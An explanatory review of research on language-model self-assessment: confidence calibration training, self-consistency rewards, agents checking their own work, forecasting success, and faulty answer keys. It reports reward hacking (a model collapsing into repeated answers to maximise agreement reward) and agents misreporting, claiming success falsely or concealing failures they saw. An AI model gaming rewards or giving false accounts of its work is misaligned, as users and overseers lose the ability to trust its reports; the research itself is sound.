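Confidence can also be called honest if it accurately reports how settled a model is on an answer, whether or not the answer is right. If a model gives the same answer in 60% of its samples, 60% confidence is honest in this sense. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), from Yale and Google, trained models to report their confidence this way. They call a model faithful if its stated confidence in each sentence matches how consistently it makes the same claim when sampled again.

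Their method has the model assess itself twice. It first states a confidence for each sentence of its answer. Then it predicts what share of those confidences are faithful, and the researchers compare the prediction with the true share:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − true share)²

If an answer's confidences are more faithful than average for that question, training multiplies this part of its advantage by 1 + Z. For example, if 90% of an answer's confidences are faithful and the model predicts 90%, the multiplier is 2. If it predicts 20%, the multiplier is 1.51. Training therefore reinforces faithful answers most strongly when the model also accurately predicted how faithful they were. Accuracy and ordinary calibration earn separate rewards.

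Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten sets that also covered science and mathematics. They scored faithfulness from 0 to 1.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

With a special prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. These comparisons favour the small models because they were trained for this measure and the large ones were not. Qwen benefited mostly through transfer to other datasets. Ordinary reinforcement learning had also raised its trivia score, from 0.53 to 0.75, but had made it less faithful on six of the other nine datasets.

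A model's stated confidence can faithfully reflect how consistently it gives an answer without reflecting whether the answer is correct. On Llama, metacognitive feedback made the model more faithful but gave a worse Brier score than ordinary reinforcement learning, 0.26 against 0.20. If a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample, the faithful confidence is 100%. The method can therefore get a model to report uncertainty it already has, but it can't create uncertainty about an error the model makes consistently.

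### What models learn when they train to predict their accuracy

Training a model to predict its accuracy, instead of its consistency, might seem to avoid that problem. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tested what models learn from it. They used ten small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. The questions were multiple-choice and covered science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without a chain of thought, so the researchers could read accuracy and consistency directly from the probabilities of the options. Accuracy on a question is the probability of the right option. Consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are:

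consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability.

The two measures can differ sharply. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%, its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is right. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 otherwise.

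The researchers first asked each model to state its expected accuracy on a question before answering it. These estimates barely correlated with true accuracy (0.04 on average). They then trained a copy of each model, together with a probe that read its last layer, to predict the original model's accuracy. On topics not used in training, the correlation rose to 0.73, and it improved for every model and every set of questions.

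Part of this rise comes from a change in method, because the researchers took the first estimate from the model's words and the second from a trained probe. Other probing studies suggest that some of the information may already have been in the untrained models' activations, so the 0.04 doesn't show that those models lacked it.

After training on medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on new medical topics correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was high on questions it usually got right, lower on questions where its answers varied, and high again on many questions it got wrong nearly every time. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although its true accuracy on many questions was far lower.

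In arithmetic the pattern reversed, and the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test problems were new but closely resembled the training problems, whereas a new medical topic such as ophthalmology was quite different from the training topics. When the arithmetic-trained models answered science and medical questions, their confidence followed consistency again.

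To check that similarity was responsible, Yax and colleagues measured how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to the training data. Confidence was closer to true accuracy on questions that resembled the training data and closer to consistency on those that didn't. The models learned to follow consistency early in training and accuracy later.

The researchers compare these signals to first-person and third-person knowledge. A model's consistency provides information about its current state and is available for any question. Tracking accuracy is more like the knowledge of an observer who has seen the model's past results and learned that it is bad at, say, multiplying large numbers. This can help detect even an error the model repeats confidently, but only on familiar kinds of question.

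Training taught the models to do more than guess how difficult a question is in general, but it did not give them a general ability to detect errors. On unfamiliar topics, they still give high confidence to wrong answers that they strongly favour. The result may not extend to models that reason first, because the trained models gave their estimates before answering and had no argument to inspect, whereas DeepSeek's proof-writing model had a full proof to check.

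### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

If consistency is the signal that transfers best, a model might improve by training on it directly, without an answer key. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For each mathematics problem, the model wrote 32 solutions. Every solution that reached the most common answer earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0.

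At first, this training worked about as well as training with the true answers. At its best, the model was roughly twice as accurate on new competition problems as it had been before training. On two of the three training sets, its peak performance matched that of a model trained with the true answers. On the third and hardest, DAPO, it reached 75% of that model's final performance.

The early gains make sense because the majority answer is right more often than a single solution. But the reward also reinforces mistakes. If 20 of 32 solutions reach the same wrong answer and the other 12 are right, training makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. The next majority will then be larger, and the model will receive more reward for the same error.

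After 400 to 600 training steps on DAPO, accuracy peaked and began to fall, and it later collapsed while the reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earned the maximum reward because all 32 solutions always agreed, but their agreement was no longer evidence that the answer was correct.

The collapse didn't happen when the researchers trained the model on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model soon settled on one answer to each problem, and once all its solutions agreed, they all earned the same reward, which left the model nothing to learn from. On a large set, new problems kept pushing the model towards more agreement.

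Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, which requires outside information. Another was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, where the model's majority answer is more often right. They could find these without an answer key by choosing the problems on which the model's answers agreed most.

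The third was to take the majority answers from the untrained model once and keep them fixed. The model could then no longer change the target in its own favor, and training stayed stable. The model also reached about the same accuracy as it did with constantly updated majorities. Much of the improvement therefore came from information already in the untrained model's votes, as the theory of closed loops would predict.

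## How agents check their own work in practice

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. Agents can run the code they have written, query a database or submit a proof to a checker. Each result is information from outside the model, so the proof that a closed loop gains no information doesn't apply to agents.

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which GLM-5.2, a large open model, had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a program that checks proofs. The model wrote a full proof and ran the checker, which reported an error on line 13. It worked out that it had applied an assumption in the wrong direction, replaced that step and ran the checker again, which found no errors.

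The checker reported whether the work passed, but the model had to decide to run it, interpret the message and find a fix. The question is then whether the agent picks a check that could expose its mistake and uses the result well, rather than whether reviewing the work again adds information.

Some of an agent's mistakes produce no sign that anything went wrong. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that carried out business tasks by writing code for a company's management software. Faulty code raised an error message, but the software accepted most bad business decisions without one. In one case, the agent invented a rule that damaged LED boards must go in the fridge and wrote working code that followed it. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was right.

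### Ten agents on terminal tasks

To find out how often an agent's own checks reach the right conclusion, Luo and colleagues ran agents built on ten models three times on each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench 2.1, where agents work by typing commands into a computer's terminal. The researchers had to recover the solution as it stood at the first check, because the agent may have changed it afterward, so the final result of a run doesn't show whether the check was right.

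Three language models read the record of each run, marked the command that first produced a complete solution, and labelled the result of the checks that followed, up to the first repair. The researchers then started a fresh copy of the computer, replayed the agent's commands through the marked command, and ran the benchmark's official test. The replay gave a usable result in 98% of attempts.

The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of cases. When a check indicated an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. But the agents caught only 61.4% of wrong solutions and repaired only 49.4% of the errors they caught. The table shows five of the ten models and the average for all ten.

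| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions caught | Passed solutions that were right | Caught errors repaired | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 42.2% | 32.7% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
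| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Average of ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 51.5% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

On average, 51.5% of the solutions that passed the agent's own check were right, compared with 31.9% of first solutions, so the verifier gain was almost 20 percentage points. Passing roughly doubled the odds that a solution was right, compared with a 15% increase for the small models in VeriMap, which had no tools. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but we would expect a difference in this direction if running a program reveals errors that rereading it doesn't.

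Accuracy rose by 25.4 points on average between the first complete solution and the final one, a surprisingly large gain given how many errors the checks missed. Out of 1,000 attempts by GPT-5.5, about 492 first solutions would be right and 508 wrong. The first check would catch 252 of the wrong ones, and the agent would repair 190 of those, for a total of 682 right solutions. The actual total was 787. Luo and colleagues scored only the first round of checks, so most of the other 105 or so probably had errors that the first check missed and a later one found. By the same calculation for all ten models, errors caught in the first round account for about 18 of the 25 points.

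The stronger models caught a smaller share of their errors than the weaker ones, probably because their remaining errors are subtler. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in models without tools. The stronger models were much better at repairing errors, though, and the repair rate had a correlation of 0.98 with final accuracy across the ten models. This doesn't prove that better repair causes better results, because a repair counts only if the final solution is right, and a model that is good at solving tasks will tend to be good at fixing its errors too.

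### What the recordings can't separate

Checking was nearly universal partly because Luo and colleagues defined it broadly. They counted any action that gathered evidence about the finished solution, even confirming that a file existed. That check passed if the file was there, even if its contents were wrong. Some of the missed errors were therefore in parts of the solution that the agent never tested, so better judgment about the output would not have revealed them.

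The definition of a caught error is also generous, because it includes any error visible in the output, even if the agent didn't notice it at first. Some of the unrepaired errors may therefore be ones the agent overlooked rather than ones it couldn't fix. The 61.4% is best read as how often the agents' checks produced evidence of an error. It doesn't measure how well the models judged that evidence.

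Observation also can't show what a model would have done with another model's solution or test results. Each agent checked its own work with tests it chose, so a low catch rate could come from hard-to-find errors, weak tests or careless reading. An experiment could separate these causes by giving several agents the same faulty solution, and then the same test output.

The labels are fairly reliable. At least two of the three labelling models gave the same label on 96% of runs, and each matched human-corrected labels on 77% to 87% of a small sample. All the agents ran in the same software, Terminus-2. Its standard prompt has no instruction to check work, so the habit seems to come from the models. Other software might still change how often and how well they check.

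### Training on an agent's own mistakes

A common way to improve a small agent is to train it to imitate a stronger one's complete solutions. These examples show the stronger agent checking its own work, which contains different mistakes from the small agent's. Luo and colleagues tried an alternative called Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation. The small agent works until it has a complete solution. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, then takes over in the same session, checks the solution, repairs any fault and checks again. The researchers keep the run only if the final result passes the official test, and they train the small agent to imitate only GLM-5.2's part.

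The two methods were compared on the same training tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, tests whether the training carries over to different work.

| Model | Training | TerminalBench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 26.6% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Whole solutions by the teacher | 27.7% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Teacher takes over to check | 36.3% | 59.8% |
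| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 46.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Whole solutions by the teacher | 55.1% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Teacher takes over to check | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | None | 38.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Whole solutions by the teacher | 45.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Teacher takes over to check | 49.8% | 70.0% |

Kumar and colleagues had similar trouble when they trained Gemini on corrections of mistakes it no longer made. To test whether the source of the mistakes mattered, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples whose first solutions came from different models. Qwen3.5-9B reached 33.3% after training on its own first solutions and 29.2% after training on the teacher's, a difference of only about twice the typical variation between runs.

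Averaged over the three models, first solutions became 5.5 points more accurate, so only part of the improvement came from checking. The average gain from first to final solution grew by 7.2 points, which reflects both better detection of errors and better repair.

### Agents that forecast their own success

A user might want to know how likely an agent is to succeed before giving it a long task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, though most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they went on to solve. The researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning so that no model could solve a task before giving its estimate.

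They also tested whether experience helps. A model received nine job offers in turn, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. Half the jobs were within its ability, so accepting all or none of them would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the ones it could do would earn 50 cents per offer. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many jobs as before despite its failures, and earned about nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept about half and made a profit, although it became no better at telling which jobs it could do. It could already tell to some extent, but had been setting its threshold for accepting jobs too low, as several models did in the Delegate Game.

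An agent's forecast of its own success does not always improve as it works through a task. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every command on SWE-bench Verified. Only four were significantly better at separating successes from failures after submitting their solution than after the first command. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, then slowly rose just as high on many they would fail.

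*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder software tasks and had separate copies of the same model estimate the chance of success. One copy saw only the task and the existing code, another reviewed the finished solution, and a third reviewed it after being told to look for bugs.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted on review | AUROC before the task | AUROC on review | AUROC after bug hunt |
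|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the solution didn't improve the estimates and may have made them worse, though none of these differences in AUROC is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution draws attention away from what makes the task hard. When the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, their forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would have to know an exact internal name. The reviewer saw tidy code and gave an 82% chance, but the solution failed.

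Looking for bugs made all three models less overconfident. GPT's confidence fell by the same amount on good and bad solutions, so it got no better at telling them apart. Claude's and Gemini's confidence fell more on the bad solutions, which suggests that they detected real problems, but the sample is too small to be sure.

Copies that watched the work in progress became less confident as it went on, but no better at telling successes from failures. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, and its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. The Claude models in the earlier study became more confident, but the two results may not conflict. Those models were judging their own work as they did it, while Kaddour and colleagues used an outside copy, a different Claude model and harder tasks.

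The reviewers could read files but couldn't run code, so this largely tested their judgment without external feedback. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from agents that could keep gathering evidence. Five open models with 27 billion to about a trillion parameters answered research questions by searching the web, and stated their confidence after every step. Their final confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC was highest, at about 0.89, on BrowseComp, where the answer is hard to find but the agent can compare a candidate with each clue in the question. It was about 0.79 on Humanity's Last Exam.

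Halfway through a search, no measure of confidence had an average AUROC above 0.60. Agents often abandon one line of search for another, so early confidence may refer to one the agent later drops. In one run, an agent looked for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried different combinations of clues, then rose to 95% once it found Francis L. Bartels and confirmed the details. Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting an agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low.

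An agent's forecast before it starts work may reflect only how hard the task looks. Outsiders can make useful forecasts too. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts success on coding tasks with a statistical model that combines features of the task with the agent's past ability. Training could improve an agent's own forecasts, but methods such as RLCR reward calibrated confidence in a single answer. According to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), no earlier method trained an agent to predict the outcome of a long task.

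### Unfounded claims of success

Users of an agent often see only its closing message, so developers now test whether those messages are true. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers false reports in coding tasks, including claims to have completed or verified work. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made such reports about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, where the search tool didn't work, Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so their results compare the two models but don't estimate how often either misleads people in ordinary use.

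OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models. An automatic monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.6% of cases for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. Minor misbehaviour includes overstating confidence and exaggerating success.

The trend may not be steady. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a November report in The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's own tests. The article doesn't identify the model used for comparison, so this is weak evidence of a decline.

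Summaries of Anthropic's June 2026 system card also report mixed results. Digital Applied (2026) lists a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. But *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes recurring failures in 886 sessions of internal use, in which Claude Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

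These tests measure honesty as well as self-assessment. An agent may claim success because it never checked its work or because its check missed the fault, but it may also have seen the failure and concealed it. In the last case, the agent judged its work correctly but gave a false report. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model was more willing than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert things it knew to be untrue, a problem that better calibration wouldn't fix.

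### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, an agent can check a proof without relying on the model's own judgment. If the proof is written in Lean, a language for formal proofs, a small program can check each step against fixed logical rules. The program rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

A formal proof checker has a false acceptance rate of practically zero, so nearly every proof it accepts is correct, even if the model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts. The model can be a poor judge of its own work and still produce reliable results, as long as it can keep trying.

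Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement as written, but not whether the statement means what the mathematician intended. If a model leaves out a condition when translating a question into Lean, it may prove something easier than what was asked. Somebody still has to read the statement, but that is far less work than checking the proof.

### When the answer key is wrong

Physics has no equivalent of Lean for most calculations, so researchers compare the model's answer with one worked out by a person. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) did this with 50 unpublished research problems. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the literature and write scripts for its calculations, got 49 of the final answers right.

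Such a comparison is only as reliable as the answer key, and some keys contain many mistakes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts examine 98 questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam on which the grader had rejected the model's answer. They attributed only eight of the rejections to the model's errors, four to grading mistakes, and 86 to faults in the question or its official answer. Removing the faulty questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average accuracy from 47% to 79%. The experts also found faults in 30 problems from a set of 50 on condensed matter, and correcting them raised the model's accuracy from 61% to 87%.

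A faulty answer key can greatly distort measured calibration. Suppose a model gives every answer 80% confidence and 79% of its answers are right. If the key marks only 47% as right, the model appears overconfident by 33 points instead of 1. The faulty key also lowers AUROC, because right answers that the model was sure of count as confident mistakes.

The corrected accuracies may be somewhat too high, since auditing only rejected answers misses wrong answers that the key accepts. Still, they add to the doubts about the large calibration errors reported for Humanity's Last Exam, at least in physics. Studies of agents could have the same problem. If an official test rejects a working solution, an agent that correctly judged the solution to work will appear to have missed an error.
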